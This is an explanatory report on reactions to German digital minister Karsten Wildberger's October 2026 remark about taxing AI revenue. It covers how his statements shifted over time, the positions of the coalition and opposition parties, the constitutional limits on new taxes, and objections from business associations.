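# Reactions to German digital minister Karsten Wildberger's proposal to tax AI revenues

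## What did Wildberger propose, and did he take it back?

Karsten Wildberger is Germany's Federal Minister for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation and a member of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). On 13 October 2026 the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel published an interview in which he said that Germany must tax the very high revenue made with artificial intelligence and use the money to pay for changes in the labour market. German media reported this as a call for a new tax. The same day he told two broadcasters that he was not talking about new taxes. In late November he described a tax on AI as something to consider in the longer term, once AI had brought growth. He did not give a rate, a tax base or a date in any of these statements. The remark set off a debate over whether and how Germany should tax AI.

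Before he joined the government in May 2025, Wildberger ran Ceconomy, the listed retail group that owns the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. His ministry was created that month. The transport ministry had handled digital policy under the previous government. Chancellor Friedrich Merz's CDU governs with its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, and the Social Democrats (SPD).

Until October, Wildberger had spoken of AI mostly as something Germany needed more of. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Wildberger, 2026), a speech to parliament on 20 March about implementing the EU's AI regulation, he described a founder from Munich whose AI made production processes up to 20 percent more efficient. He said her first customer was a US company because the legal framework there was quicker and simpler, and that this must not happen to Germany.

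### How a tax becomes law

A digital minister cannot introduce a tax on his own. The finance ministry is responsible for tax policy, and its officials draft tax laws and circulate them among the other ministries before the cabinet votes. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, comments on the draft, and the Bundestag, the elected parliament, debates, amends and passes it. The bill then returns to the Bundesrat, whose consent is required if the states or municipalities receive any of the revenue, as they do from income tax, corporation tax and value-added tax. The Bundesrat and members of the Bundestag can also introduce bills themselves. Parliament can also ask the government for a bill, and a Green motion sought one for a national digital tax that would apply until a European or international solution took effect.

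Wildberger has one vote in cabinet, but the government's rules of procedure give the finance minister more power over financial matters. If the finance minister objects to such a decision, it fails unless a majority of all ministers, the chancellor included, votes for it a second time. The other large party also runs the finance ministry. DPA's *German minister* (2026), a report from May, names the Social Democrat Lars Klingbeil as its head.

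The constitution also limits which taxes the state can create. Article 106 lists the types of tax and specifies who receives the revenue from each. According to parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), the state has no free right to invent taxes beyond those types. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a tax on nuclear fuel because it did not fit any type that the federation could use. Anyone drafting a tax on AI revenue would therefore have to show which listed type it belonged to. The alternative is a levy that is not legally a tax. The constitution has no closed list of such levies, but the research service notes that the state may raise them only under certain conditions.

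### The kinds of tax in the debate

Much of the later argument is about the tax base, the amount to which the tax rate applies. An AI revenue tax applies to what companies take in from selling AI, whether or not they make a profit. At a rate of, say, 3 percent, a hypothetical company that sells €100 million of AI services a year in Germany and spends €110 million doing so would owe €3 million. It would owe nothing under a profit tax, such as German corporation tax, which applies to what remains after costs. Nor would it owe anything under an excess-profits tax (*Übergewinnsteuer*), an extra tax on profits above a level treated as normal. The German press uses "AI tax" (*KI-Steuer*) loosely for any tax aimed at AI, whether on revenue, profit or use, which is one reason people in this debate sometimes misunderstand each other.

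The AI revenue tax is similar to the digital levy (*Digitalabgabe*), a proposed charge on the revenues of large online platforms that the coalition agreed to examine. BVDW (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, distinguishes such a levy from a digital tax by its legal form and the fixed purpose of the money it raises, but notes that both apply to the revenue of particular digital services. Austria has had a similar charge since 2020. According to a Bundestag paper on the German plan, it takes 5 percent of paid online advertising, but only from companies with at least €750 million in worldwide revenue and €25 million from online advertising in Austria.

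In Germany, social insurance contributions pay for pensions and for health, long-term care and unemployment cover. They are charged on wages and shared by employer and employee. In 2026 they come to about 42 percent of gross pay, up to certain income ceilings, according to *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (Cornelißen, 2026), a commentary on the AI website KIberblick. Earnings from machines and software are not charged, so a firm that automates a job saves its share of the contributions along with the wage. A value-added levy (*Wertschöpfungsabgabe*) would charge firms on their profits as well as their wages to fund social insurance.

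Trade tax (*Gewerbesteuer*) is a tax on business profits that goes mainly to municipalities. If a company has sites in several municipalities, they divide its trade tax according to the wages it pays in each. Frischholz explains in *Digitalminister will Steuer für KI-Umsätze*, a report on the technology site ComputerBase, that a data centre with few staff can therefore bring its host town very little trade tax, even after a large investment.

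Value-added tax also matters for interpreting Wildberger's words, because Germans commonly call it *Umsatzsteuer*, literally "revenue tax". This existing tax is part of the price of most goods and services, including AI subscriptions. Businesses that buy AI can usually deduct it, so it falls mainly on private customers. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to the value-added levy.

### The Tagesspiegel interview

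The tax was one of several topics in the interview. The Tagesspiegel's headline was about Wildberger's hope that OpenAI and Google would not use the world as a test laboratory, but the news agencies led their reports with his sentence about the tax.

The fullest agency report, from dts, appeared at six in the morning on Unternehmen-Heute as *Digitalminister will KI-Umsätze besteuern* ("Digital minister wants to tax AI revenue"). According to the report, Wildberger was responding to a proposal by Microsoft founder Bill Gates to tax robots and AI. "We must tax the extremely high revenue from this technology," he said. He said Germany could use the money to finance the *Umbau* (restructuring) of the labour market, adding "that is also my approach". The word he used for what should be taxed was *Umsatz*, which means revenue or turnover, not profit.

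Wildberger wanted the revenue to help workers move into new jobs. He expected AI to change working life fundamentally and employment to grow in the long run, "but in other jobs than today". People would have to retrain, for instance for the skilled trades or care, and he said paying for this would take growth and openness "to other instruments". His argument is more optimistic than the usual one for taxing automation. Gates wants a tax to weaken the incentive to replace people with machines, while Wildberger said nothing about slowing automation.

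Wildberger also said that where growth and value arise in Germany, taxes must be paid in Germany too. Cornelißen sees this as a separate, older question about where large platforms pay tax on the value they create, and thinks it has only a marginal connection with AI. It is certainly a different point from Wildberger's first. Most finance ministers would agree that value should be taxed where it arises, but that principle doesn't imply a tax on revenue, which could fall entirely on foreign companies selling into Germany.

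The interviewer also asked whether Wildberger would hold to a digital tax if President Donald Trump threatened punitive tariffs. Wildberger left that open, replying that a fair system was of course needed globally as well, but that he was more occupied at the moment with how Germany could produce growth and value from AI itself.

Wildberger spent a good part of the conversation on that concern. In the passages Frischholz quotes, he said the greatest risk for Germany was becoming dependent on others for deep tech, the technologies that rest on long and costly research. He said Europe did have capable AI companies and named Black Forest Labs, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha, which has merged with a Canadian start-up. He added that more start-ups had been founded in Germany this year than ever before, particularly in AI. An AI revenue tax would presumably reach these companies too unless the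 law exempted them, and Wildberger did not say whether it should.

Wildberger also left out most of the other details the finance ministry would need to draft the tax, including a rate and a date. The tax base was "revenue from this technology", which could mean the subscriptions that a model developer sells, the sales of every software product that contains a model, or even the revenue of a bank or carmaker that works with AI. Press reports interpreted this differently. Dts wrote of revenue made with AI in Germany and Frischholz of the revenue of AI companies, which would cover very different sets of taxpayers. Cornelißen expects that almost all software will contain a model within a few years, and that the line between AI revenue and other revenue would therefore be in permanent dispute.

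Wildberger also spoke as if an AI revenue tax would pay for retraining programmes, without describing how. German tax receipts go into the general budget by default, so the money would reach those programmes only if parliament allocated it to them, in the tax law or in each year's budget.

### What he said afterwards

That morning, dpa-AFX's headline, *Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern* (2026), presented the minister as arguing for a tax on AI revenue in Germany. ntv's headline, *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026), published online shortly after seven, presented him as demanding one.

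By the afternoon Wildberger was correcting the impression in remarks to ntv and its sister channel RTL. "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes," he said, according to a dts report that Unternehmen-Heute published at 16:11 as *Wildberger setzt auf KI-Wachstum statt zusätzlicher KI-Steuer* ("Wildberger counts on AI growth instead of an additional AI tax"). He proposed letting the growth come first, which he said required no additional tax. Large growth would bring more public revenue, which Germany would need. "And the other thing we will discuss then," he added. The government also planned to hold strategic talks about the right regulatory framework.

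The broadcasters asked whether the tech giants in particular should pay. "That is a discussion we can have," Wildberger answered, but he then asked, "How can we tax something whose value creation we do not master ourselves?" He said Germany had to develop its own technology and digital business models, and become stronger in platforms and payment systems. The country had missed out on too much value, he said, and on the jobs and tax revenue that came with it.

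Wildberger's question is not a very strong argument against an AI revenue tax. Governments that tax digital revenue usually do so because the sellers are abroad and report little profit in the country where they sell. Austria's tax on online advertising, for example, applies to platforms' sales in Austria and did not require a domestic search engine. The question makes better sense as a point about how much tax a country can collect. A country that hosts successful AI companies collects corporation tax, trade tax and wage tax from them and their staff, and a few percent of a foreign company's sales may be small in comparison.

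He went furthest at the Arbeitgebertag, the annual conference of the German employers' associations, where he said "We have enough taxes" and called the debate about his remark a *schwierige Verkürzung*, roughly a "problematic abridgement". These quotations are second-hand, since Cornelißen's article of 14 October took them from the business newspaper Handelsblatt, and there is little context around them. His complaint is still clear enough. He thought the reports had shortened his point until it was misleading.

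ComputerBase still had a tax on AI revenue in the headline of its report, which it published at 18:40 that day, more than two hours after dts had reported the minister's correction.

The subject came up again in November, at an event held by the magazine Politico. According to a dts report of 24 November, Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* ("Wildberger puts the brakes on the debate about an AI levy"), he said AI first had to come into use and create additional growth. The country would then need the revenue from existing taxes to deal with the effects on the labour market, "at least in part", and to bring people into other jobs. In the longer term, if the growth had arrived, one could think about other models. He was more open to a tax on the large digital corporations than he had been in October. He thought it very legitimate to ask whether they contribute enough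 to the community, given their market power and profits. But he said taxes alone were not the answer, and he would ask just as forcefully what Europe needed to have such a platform of its own, since a successful European one could contribute far more.

Wildberger also shifted his position on basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. On the day of the Tagesspiegel interview, dts also reported, in Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*, that he wanted to keep examining the concept as a response to upheavals that AI might cause in the labour market. By 1 December he thought the debate premature. "First I have to use technology to generate growth," he told the news agency dpa in an interview published as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI*. That growth then had to help people through the restructuring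 where necessary. He considered growth rates beyond the forecast four or five percent "totally realistic", provided that Germany adopted AI much faster.

The word for restructuring was again *Umbau*. In October the money for it was to come from taxing AI revenue, but in December it was to come from growth, and the report doesn't mention a tax on AI.

### Two readings of his words

One reading of this sequence is that Wildberger called for a new tax in the morning, met with alarm, and withdrew the proposal by the evening. His later account suggests instead that he had always meant that AI would make the economy grow, that Germany's existing taxes would then bring in more, and that this money would pay for retraining. By that account, the press turned one sentence into a call for a new tax.

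The October sentence fits the first reading much better. It refers to taxing revenue, whereas corporation tax and trade tax fall on profit and wage tax falls on pay. If Wildberger had only meant that growth raises tax receipts, he would have had no reason to mention revenue, and as a former chief executive of a listed company he knows how it differs from profit. Value-added tax does fall on revenue, so the sentence could just about refer to that. But companies that sell AI to German consumers already have to charge it, so "we must tax" would be an odd way to describe it.

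The end of the sentence also suggests that he meant a new tax. Wildberger was asked about a proposal to tax robots and AI, and he said that this was "also" his approach, which most naturally means that he agreed with the tax, if not with Gates's reason for it. His reply about Trump is weaker evidence for the same reading. The questioner assumed that there was a digital tax to defend. If Wildberger had meant ordinary corporation tax, he could simply have said that no new tax was being proposed, but he did not.

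Other parts of the interview support the second reading. Wildberger listed growth before "other instruments" when he said what retraining requires. Existing profit taxes already aim to do what he described, which is to collect tax where value arises. He was also discussing basic income at the time, so "other instruments" may have meant that as well as a tax. An extra charge on AI sales would also fit poorly with his speech to parliament in March, when he said that slow rules were driving German AI companies to American customers.

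The complaint that the press had shortened Wildberger's remarks has some merit for the headlines, which left out growth altogether, but little for the reports beneath them. Dts quoted his sentence about the tax in full, along with the surrounding remarks on growth and German value creation. German newspapers also commonly let politicians check their quotations before printing an interview. If the Tagesspiegel did so here, Wildberger's office had read the sentence before publication.

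His later statements weaken the second reading, perhaps more than he intended. If he had only ever meant ordinary taxes on growth, there would have been no "other thing" left to discuss once the growth arrived. The "other models" he mentioned in November also went beyond existing taxes, and his phrase "at least in part" left open whether existing taxes would raise enough.

But the same phrases also suggest that he did not withdraw the tax. "I am not talking about new taxes" describes what he was discussing that afternoon and does not rule a tax out. dts accordingly wrote that he wanted no AI tax "for now". Only "We have enough taxes" sounds like a refusal. That remark has the weakest sourcing and was made to the audience most likely to applaud it, and the option was open again six weeks later.

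The record best supports the view that Wildberger endorsed the idea of an AI revenue tax when a journalist asked him about it, without having worked it out, and then postponed it. He said growth must come first but never said how much would be enough, so neither reading is entirely right.

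## How did the coalition parties, the finance ministry and the opposition respond?

Wildberger's remark divided his own party. Karin Prien, a deputy chair of the CDU, publicly supported taxing AI about two weeks later, while Economy Minister Katherina Reiche wanted Germany to introduce AI first and Chancellor Merz was rather critical. The SPD had been discussing a different tax, on the excess profits of AI companies, since early September. Among the opposition parties in the Bundestag, the Left and the Greens want an AI tax, while the AfD attacked the idea. As far as is known, neither Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil nor his ministry has commented publicly on Wildberger's proposal.

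### What the SPD discussed in September

The SPD parliamentary group took up the subject almost six weeks before the Tagesspiegel interview. On 3 September, at the start of a two-day retreat, its leader Matthias Miersch said the group would discuss whether AI companies should pay an excess-profits tax once their profits passed a certain threshold. According to an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute, *SPD-Fraktion diskutiert Übergewinnsteuer auf KI-Konzerne*, he described this as part of a "perspective discussion" that would also cover the concentration of market power in AI and its consequences for democracy, the labour market and the social security system. AFP reported no figure for the threshold or the rate.

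Miersch was talking about a handful of very successful companies, whereas the tax Wildberger described in October could reach any start-up with customers.

The group planned to adopt a paper called *Damit Fortschritt bei allen ankommt: gute Arbeit im KI-Zeitalter* ("So that progress reaches everyone: good work in the AI age") on the second day. AFP had seen a seven-page draft and quoted mostly what it said about the workplace. The SPD wanted companies to involve trade union representatives early in decisions about AI, and it wanted more jobs covered by collective agreements, so that machines would not take over the well-paid tasks and leave people with the badly paid ones. It also insisted that it did not want to slow AI down.

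The draft said that wage-tax revenue might be lost if firms automated more and more jobs, so "all people in work" and "further sources of income and value creation" should gradually contribute to social security. Its examples were profits from AI productivity gains, a possible "AI dividend", and a greater contribution from capital income. The SPD also promised to ensure that "large technology companies are finally taxed fairly".

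These ideas would affect very different people. Bringing everyone in work into social insurance would require contributions from civil servants and many self-employed people who do not pay them now. The SPD wanted this long before the current debate, and it does not depend on AI. A charge on capital income could affect landlords and small shareholders as well as the owners of AI companies. "AI dividend" could mean several things, from a state shareholding in AI companies to a levy on them, and the passages AFP quoted do not define it. Only the promise about technology companies directly targets the firms that sell AI.

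AFP's summary of the draft also links lost wage tax to the funding of pensions, care and health. This is slightly too simple, because wage tax funds federal, state and municipal budgets. But the SPD's worry is reasonable, because automation also reduces social insurance contributions, and the federal budget heavily subsidises the pension system.

### What the final paper said

The group adopted the paper on 4 September. Its central passage on funding, as quoted by Cornelißen, closely follows the draft. The SPD wants to finance the welfare state more broadly because the state may lose wage-tax revenue as machines take over more tasks. It wants all people in work, and further sources of income and value creation, to gradually contribute more. Cornelißen notes that the group did not specify an instrument, a rate or a tax base.

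The SPD did not commit itself to an excess-profits tax on AI companies, but its members probably did not drop one either. Miersch had spoken of a discussion about longer-term prospects, and the tax does not appear in the parts of the draft that AFP quoted. The group seems to have debated the idea alongside a paper mainly about working conditions, and then adopted the general language it had already drafted.

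Press coverage made the SPD's position seem firmer than it was. Around the start of the retreat, one agency report was headlined *SPD will KI-Gewinne stärker besteuern* (2026), "SPD wants to tax AI profits more heavily". By 4 September, dpa-AFX's report, *SPD-Fraktion* (2026), had a headline about distributing AI gains "wisely and fairly". The headlines came from different agencies, so the change of tone doesn't prove much, but the second is closer to what the members adopted.

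The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's own summary of the paper did not mention a tax. On its web page about the retreat, *Für zukunftsfeste Arbeit und ein krisenfestes Land* (2026), the group summed up the paper as "no fear of AI" and a demand to bring employees along through co-determination, data protection and training. The same page reports that Labour Minister Bärbel Bas (SPD) told the members that Germany had to regain technological leadership, a goal Wildberger could share.

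Cornelißen thinks the SPD came closer to the real problem than Wildberger did. In his view, a tax on AI revenue targets the tool, while the problem is that Germany pays for its welfare state largely out of wages. He has a point about the diagnosis, but the SPD's wording could cover a levy on value added, higher taxes on dividends or more contributors to the pension system. Like Wildberger's sentence, it is too vague for the finance ministry to draft a law from.

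That week, Wildberger told the newspaper Die Zeit that China's economy had grown by more than 5 percent a year over the past decade and that Germany could reach similar rates if it handled AI well. He also warned against trying to settle everything first "in a long negotiation process", because there was too little time. AFP contrasted these remarks with the SPD's plans, but he was not commenting on the excess-profits tax.

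The Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business party that has been outside the Bundestag since the 2025 election, rejected the SPD's plans over a month before Wildberger's interview. *FDP lehnt SPD-Vorschlag für KI-Steuer ab* (2026), an agency report from the time of the retreat, describes the SPD's proposal as a new tax on AI at companies and reports that the FDP accused the SPD of misjudging "the dramatic situation in the country". The FDP was not responding to Wildberger, but a party that rejects a tax on AI profits is unlikely to welcome one on AI revenue.

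### No word from the finance ministry

Klingbeil's opinion matters more than that of any other minister except Merz, because his officials would have to write the tax law. Some indirect evidence suggests that he kept out of the debate. At the end of October the television news programme Tagesschau compiled an overview of positions within the coalition. *Ministerin Prien spricht sich für eine KI-Steuer aus, die Union ist uneins* (SecurityDog, 2026), a post on the discussion site NRDLY, summarises that overview and mentions Wildberger, Prien, Reiche, Merz and the SPD's parliamentary group, but not Klingbeil. The summary is only a few paragraphs long and may leave things out, so he may have commented after all.

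A CDU minister had just said in public that Germany must tax AI revenue, which went further than anything in the SPD's own paper and gave the party an obvious opportunity. Klingbeil could have offered to examine the idea, or asked Wildberger for a rate and a tax base. There is no sign that he did either before Wildberger said he was not talking about new taxes.

### The CDU and CSU

Karin Prien, the federal minister for education, family affairs and youth, gave the clearest support of anyone in the government. In an interview with Stern, which the news agencies reported on 29 October, she said of taxing AI, "Of course. We must arrive at new forms of taxation," according to dpa-AFX's *CDU-Vize Prien für KI-Besteuerung* (2026). The dts report of the same interview, Unternehmen-Heute's *Prien drängt auf Besteuerung von "Künstlicher Intelligenz"*, presents her as pressing for an AI tax.

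She reasoned that if value is created essentially through AI, the state must tax it too. According to SecurityDog, her argument came amid expected job losses and questions about what AI means for young people starting their careers. Wildberger was more optimistic and expected employment to grow in the long run.

Prien's phrase "new forms of taxation" was also less ambiguous than Wildberger's wording. He could later suggest that he had been thinking of extra revenue from existing taxes, but her phrase cannot mean that. She used it sixteen days after he had retreated, when anyone in the CDU leadership could see that the subject was awkward for the party.

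But Prien was no clearer than Wildberger about what to tax. SecurityDog describes her proposal as a tax on revenue made with AI, while the AfD attacked it as a tax on company profits from AI. The words attributed to her refer to *Wertschöpfung*, or value creation. Economists use the term to mean roughly a firm's wages plus its profits, but politicians often use it for economic activity in general, and she may well have meant it that way.

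Katherina Reiche, the CDU economy minister, wanted Germany to introduce AI before taxing it, according to SecurityDog's summary of 31 October. Wildberger said almost the same after retreating from his proposal. Her position postpones the tax without rejecting it, and neither minister said when a tax would be appropriate.

This order is reasonable in one respect, since a tax could raise the price of AI services just when the government wants hesitant companies to try them. But a tax that takes a percentage of revenue would collect little while German customers spend little on AI, and would grow as they spend more. The case for waiting would be stronger for a fixed charge on each AI system or user. Many companies also use AI already, and if the government waits until introduction is complete, more firms will depend on the services it wants to tax.

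SecurityDog reported that Merz had so far been "rather critical" of taxing AI. The summary includes no date or quotation from the chancellor, so it is unclear whether he objected to the timing, to a tax on revenue or to any special tax on AI. His view matters especially because the constitution lets the chancellor set the general guidelines of government policy. He also leads the CDU, so the party's chair and one of his deputies took different positions on the subject.

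No statement by a CSU politician about Wildberger's idea has come to light.

### The SPD after Wildberger's interview

SecurityDog reported that the SPD sounded more open to taxing AI than the CDU, but the evidence it cited was the SPD parliamentary group's September call for fair taxation of profits, which was not a response to Wildberger. No direct reply to him from a named SPD politician is known.

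In mid-November, Hubertus Heil, a former labour minister who was running for the SPD leadership, described companies' use of AI as an opportunity to support the struggling welfare state, according to the agency report *Heil sieht KI als Möglichkeit zur Finanzierung der Sozialsysteme* (2026). His remark fits the September paper's idea that social security should be funded from more than wages. He wasn't necessarily calling for an AI tax, since AI could also support the welfare state through growth, as Wildberger hoped.

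There were no concrete plans in the coalition at the end of October, SecurityDog adds.

### Why a new tax was hard to agree

The coalition was already fighting about taxes before AI revenue came up. On 1 September, two days before the SPD's retreat, dpa-AFX reported in *Steuerstreit* (2026) ("Tax dispute") that Klingbeil had accused Reiche of "opposition in the government" over her stance on his tax reform. In August and September, the coalition also argued about Klingbeil's call for an excess-profits tax on oil companies.

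Klingbeil and Reiche, two of the ministers whose cooperation an AI tax would need, had quarrelled over the tax reform. Reiche's ministry would examine Klingbeil's bill on behalf of the economy. Six weeks after Klingbeil publicly accused Reiche of working against her own government, Wildberger proposed a further tax, apparently without having agreed it with either of them. That made it easy for Reiche to answer that AI should come first.

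In the oil dispute, Klingbeil wanted to use the same kind of tax that Miersch mentioned for AI companies. Oil is the easier case, and the EU has already tried such a tax there. After energy prices rose in 2022, it required member states to collect at least 33 percent of the excess profits of companies in oil, gas, coal and refining, or to take an equivalent measure. Excess profit was the part of a company's profit above 120 percent of its average for 2018 to 2021. At the minimum rate, a company that had averaged €100 million and then earned €200 million would have owed €26.4 million on €80 million of excess profit.

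This calculation needs a normal period to compare with. Oil companies have one because they sold much the same product before the price rose, but a young AI company may have made only losses. The EU rules treated a negative average as zero, so if Germany copied them for AI, such a company's entire first profit would count as excess, even if it was small and followed years of expensive research. Miersch's threshold could avoid this if it were a fixed amount, such as a certain annual profit or return on capital.

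A threshold would not help with large companies, though. Google earned very high profits from advertising long before it sold access to language models, and it uses AI in advertising too. Tax officials would have to decide which part of the profit came from AI, or tax the whole company and accept that the "AI tax" was really a tax on big technology firms. They could also tax only the profit that the company reports in Germany, which is the usual argument for taxing revenue instead.

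The coalition had also committed itself to lower taxes on companies. A law it passed in 2025 cuts corporation tax from 15 percent to 10 percent in yearly steps between 2028 and 2032. The CDU and CSU regard this as an important part of their plan to revive the economy. An extra charge on one of the few industries they expect to grow strongly is hard to fit into that plan, and companies would reasonably ask whether the next successful industry would be treated the same way.

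Agreement is still possible. Parties often trade a tax one wants for relief the other wants, and with Prien's support the SPD could say it was not alone in its demand. But such a trade needs a proposal with figures, and neither Wildberger nor Prien nor the SPD had given any for an AI tax.

### The opposition

The Left responded to the debate about Wildberger within two days. In a press release on 15 October, Die Linke im Bundestag's *KI-Steuer*, its digital policy spokesperson Donata Vogtschmidt called the government's wavering over an AI tax proof of an "absolute lack of vision". She said action was urgent because what was happening with AI amounted to "the digital expropriation of Europe", and called on the government to pursue the idea as part of a digital tax and stricter platform regulation.

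Her proposal has the most specific tax base any party has offered. The Left wants to tax revenue generated in Germany from advertising, social media, search engines, trade in user data, online marketplaces, intermediary platform services, and AI applications. By then, the Left's position was closer to Wildberger's original statement than his own position was.

Because the Left would tax all the revenue types on its list, including search, advertising and AI, it matters less how income is classified when a search engine answers questions with a language model. Classification still matters in other cases, such as when a manufacturer sells accounting software or a machine with a model inside. Vogtschmidt gave no rate and no minimum company size. Austria's tax on online advertising applies only to very large companies. Without a similar limit, the Left's tax would also apply to a small German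 developer selling its first AI application.

At the beginning of December, after Wildberger had described an AI tax as a longer-term option, the Greens called for a new tax on international technology companies, according to the agency report *Grüne wollen Tech-Konzerne mit KI-Steuer belegen* (2026). The money would go into education or help to stabilise the social insurance funds. Wildberger wanted the money for a different purpose, the restructuring of the labour market, although training for adults could count as education.

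The Greens' choice of whom to tax is politically convenient because it spares the German and European start-ups that Wildberger praised. The law would have to do this indirectly, since EU rules do not allow Germany to tax a French or Irish company more heavily just for being foreign. Countries with digital taxes therefore usually set a high revenue threshold that few domestic companies reach. The Greens' earlier motion for a national digital tax suggests they are thinking of something similar. It is not clear from the report whether the AI tax would fall on revenue or profit.

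The AfD, the largest opposition party, responded to Prien rather than to Wildberger. In early November Sven Tritschler, one of its deputy leaders, attacked her in a press release, *Sven Tritschler* (2026), accusing the CDU education minister in the headline of wanting an "AI tax instead of AI innovation". The release describes her idea as a new tax on company profits from AI. The headline implies that taxing AI would come at the expense of innovation, a worry Reiche and Wildberger expressed more gently. This argument is weaker against a tax on profits than against one on revenue, because young companies often have no profits.

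The SPD, the Greens and the Left are the parties most interested in taxing AI, but they cannot pass a law together. They won 120, 85 and 64 Bundestag seats in the 2025 election, a total of 269, and a majority of all members is 316. The coalition agreement also forbids the SPD from voting with the opposition against the CDU and CSU. An AI tax in this parliament therefore needs the consent of the CDU and CSU, and Prien is the only one of their leading politicians known to have backed it after Wildberger changed course.

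## What did business and technology associations object to?

The e-commerce association bevh rejected Wildberger's idea on 16 October 2026, and no other business association is known to have answered him directly. Its head of tax, Birgit Janik, said that a tax on the use of AI would in effect tax progress and productivity. Before Wildberger's interview, two technology associations had argued against taxing digital revenue in papers on the digital levy, Bitkom in November 2025 and BVDW in September 2026. Both papers concern online platforms. The two associations argue that sellers pass such charges on to customers, that smaller firms then digitalise more slowly, that European companies have to pay too, and that doing business in Germany already costs too much. How far these objections apply to an AI revenue tax depends mostly on its rate and on which companies it exempts.

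### Who replied

Bevh represents online and mail-order retailers, most of which buy AI rather than sell it, for instance to answer customers' questions or write product descriptions. In the association's press release, Politikexpress' *KI-Steuer würde Fortschritt und Produktivität verteuern* (2026), Janik called the minister's idea absolutely the wrong approach. She said a tax would choke off investment in new technology when companies needed encouragement to improve their processes and stay competitive. She wanted the state to fund training for a changed world of work, which she said would create more value and so a larger tax base.

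Janik's alternative is very close to what Wildberger wanted. Both would have the state pay for training, and by 16 October they hardly disagreed about the funding either, since he had said three days earlier that growth should come first. The press release does not mention his retreat. Both her plan and his later position leave a funding gap, because the state would have to pay for the training before the extra tax revenue arrived. The ordinary budget could probably cover a modest programme, but a large one would require borrowing or cuts elsewhere.

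There is no known reply to Wildberger from Bitkom, the Startup Association (which represents young companies) or the KI Bundesverband (AI companies). It is unclear whether BVDW, eco (the internet industry), the BDI (manufacturers and other industrial companies), the DIHK (chambers of industry and commerce) or the BDA (employers) responded to the interview.

Six weeks later, Bitkom criticized a different tax, a planned EU tax of 3 percent on certain digital revenues. Its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, called that tax "the wrong way" in Bitkom's *Digitalsteuer belastet Europas Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026). Bitkom timed the statement for an EU summit on the long-term budget that began on 26 November. The member states nevertheless agreed to try again to introduce a digital tax, according to Rudl's *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (2026). Rohleder's statement suggests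 that Bitkom would also dislike an AI revenue tax, but he was not responding to one.

Bitkom has more than 2,200 member companies, including over 500 start-ups and almost all the large global technology firms. It says that 82 percent of its members have their headquarters in Germany and 7 percent in the United States. Those percentages reveal little about who has influence in the association, because a US corporation counts the same as a start-up with ten employees. BVDW represents companies with digital business models and others that depend on digital technology. Both associations therefore represent sellers that would owe the tax as well as customers that might pay higher prices. Their papers dwell on the small customers, who attract more sympathy, and describe a charge on very large companies as a problem for small ones. Those arguments may still be right, but the associations also have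 the large sellers' interests to defend.

### A tax on using AI or on selling it

Janik objected to a tax on the use (*Einsatz*) of AI, but Wildberger had spoken of taxing revenue. Her association's press release first says that he wants AI companies to share the costs of restructuring, then quotes her criticism of a tax that would fall on those companies' customers.

A retailer might owe a fixed amount for each AI system it runs under a tax on use, and would have to count and declare those systems. With an AI revenue tax, the company that sells the system owes the money and files the return, so Janik's complaint about additional bureaucratic hurdles would hardly concern bevh's members unless they sold AI themselves.

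Her wording has some basis in Wildberger's sentence, though, because "mit dieser Technologie" ("with this technology") can also cover revenue that a company earns with the help of AI. An online shop that recommends products with AI might then owe tax on everything it sells that way, and Janik would be right that the state was taxing use. But that tax would be very broad, and bevh itself assumed that Wildberger meant AI companies.

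If only sellers owe the tax, her objection is weaker but still applies, because sellers may raise their prices. Suppose a retailer spends €100,000 a year on AI services and the tax is 3 percent. The provider would have to charge about €3,100 more to keep the same income after tax. If the service replaces a clerk who earns €40,000, the retailer saves that wage and roughly €8,400 in employer's social insurance contributions. The saving on contributions alone is well over twice the price increase.

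A tax of a few percent would leave most of the incentive to automate in place. Calling it a tax on progress is also a weaker objection than it sounds, since nearly every tax falls on something useful, as social insurance contributions fall on employment. Janik's argument would be much stronger against a high rate or a fixed charge that a company owed before it knew whether the AI worked.

### Would customers pay?

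Bitkom (2025) argues in its November paper that any surcharge on digital goods, whatever its legal form, directly or indirectly raises prices. In a similar statement that May, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said claims that nobody would notice such a surcharge were unsupported and contradicted economic logic (Bitkom, 2025).

BVDW's *Positionspapier zur Einführung einer Digitalabgabe* (2026) is more careful. It cites experience in other countries as evidence that companies pass the cost along the supply chain, but its summary says only that they "can" do so. BVDW also admits that the effect may vary with market structure and the levy's design. Neither association gives a figure for the share of the cost that customers would pay.

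There is good evidence that large platforms pass on such taxes. After Austria introduced its tax on online advertising, Google added a 5 percent surcharge for advertisements shown there. Amazon raised its fees for sellers in France after the French digital tax of 2019. Both companies had customers who could not easily go elsewhere. A small hotel that depends on search advertising, for example, has little choice but to pay the surcharge.

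A tax on revenue lowers what an AI provider earns from each sale, so the provider will try to raise its price, but the increase will last only if customers stay. A company that has built its customer service around one provider's model will probably accept an increase of a few percent. A company has more bargaining power if it can switch between several similar models or run a freely available model on its own computers.

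A revenue threshold would strengthen that bargaining power. If small suppliers owed no tax, they could keep their prices down, and large providers would risk losing customers by raising theirs. The effect would be weaker where a small supplier has built its product on a large provider's model, as many have, because the supplier would pay more for the model if the provider raised its price, and might then have to charge more itself. Some increase in prices is likely, but Bitkom's word "every" is too strong.

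### Would small firms adopt AI more slowly?

The associations also argue that higher prices slow down the companies that most need to modernise. Bitkom says that a levy would make digital products more expensive for small and mid-sized companies just when Germany needs more and faster digitalisation. Wintergerst said the United States invests almost ten times as much in digitalisation each year as Germany does. BVDW adds that small companies often lack the money to absorb higher marketing costs at short notice. It gives the example of online advertising, which many of them rely on to find customers.

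Experts outside the associations made a similar point about AI. The day after Wildberger's interview, Kipper (2026) reported in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* that they feared for mid-sized companies. Wildberger had largely accepted the argument by November, when, according to Unternehmen-Heute, he said that AI first had to come into use.

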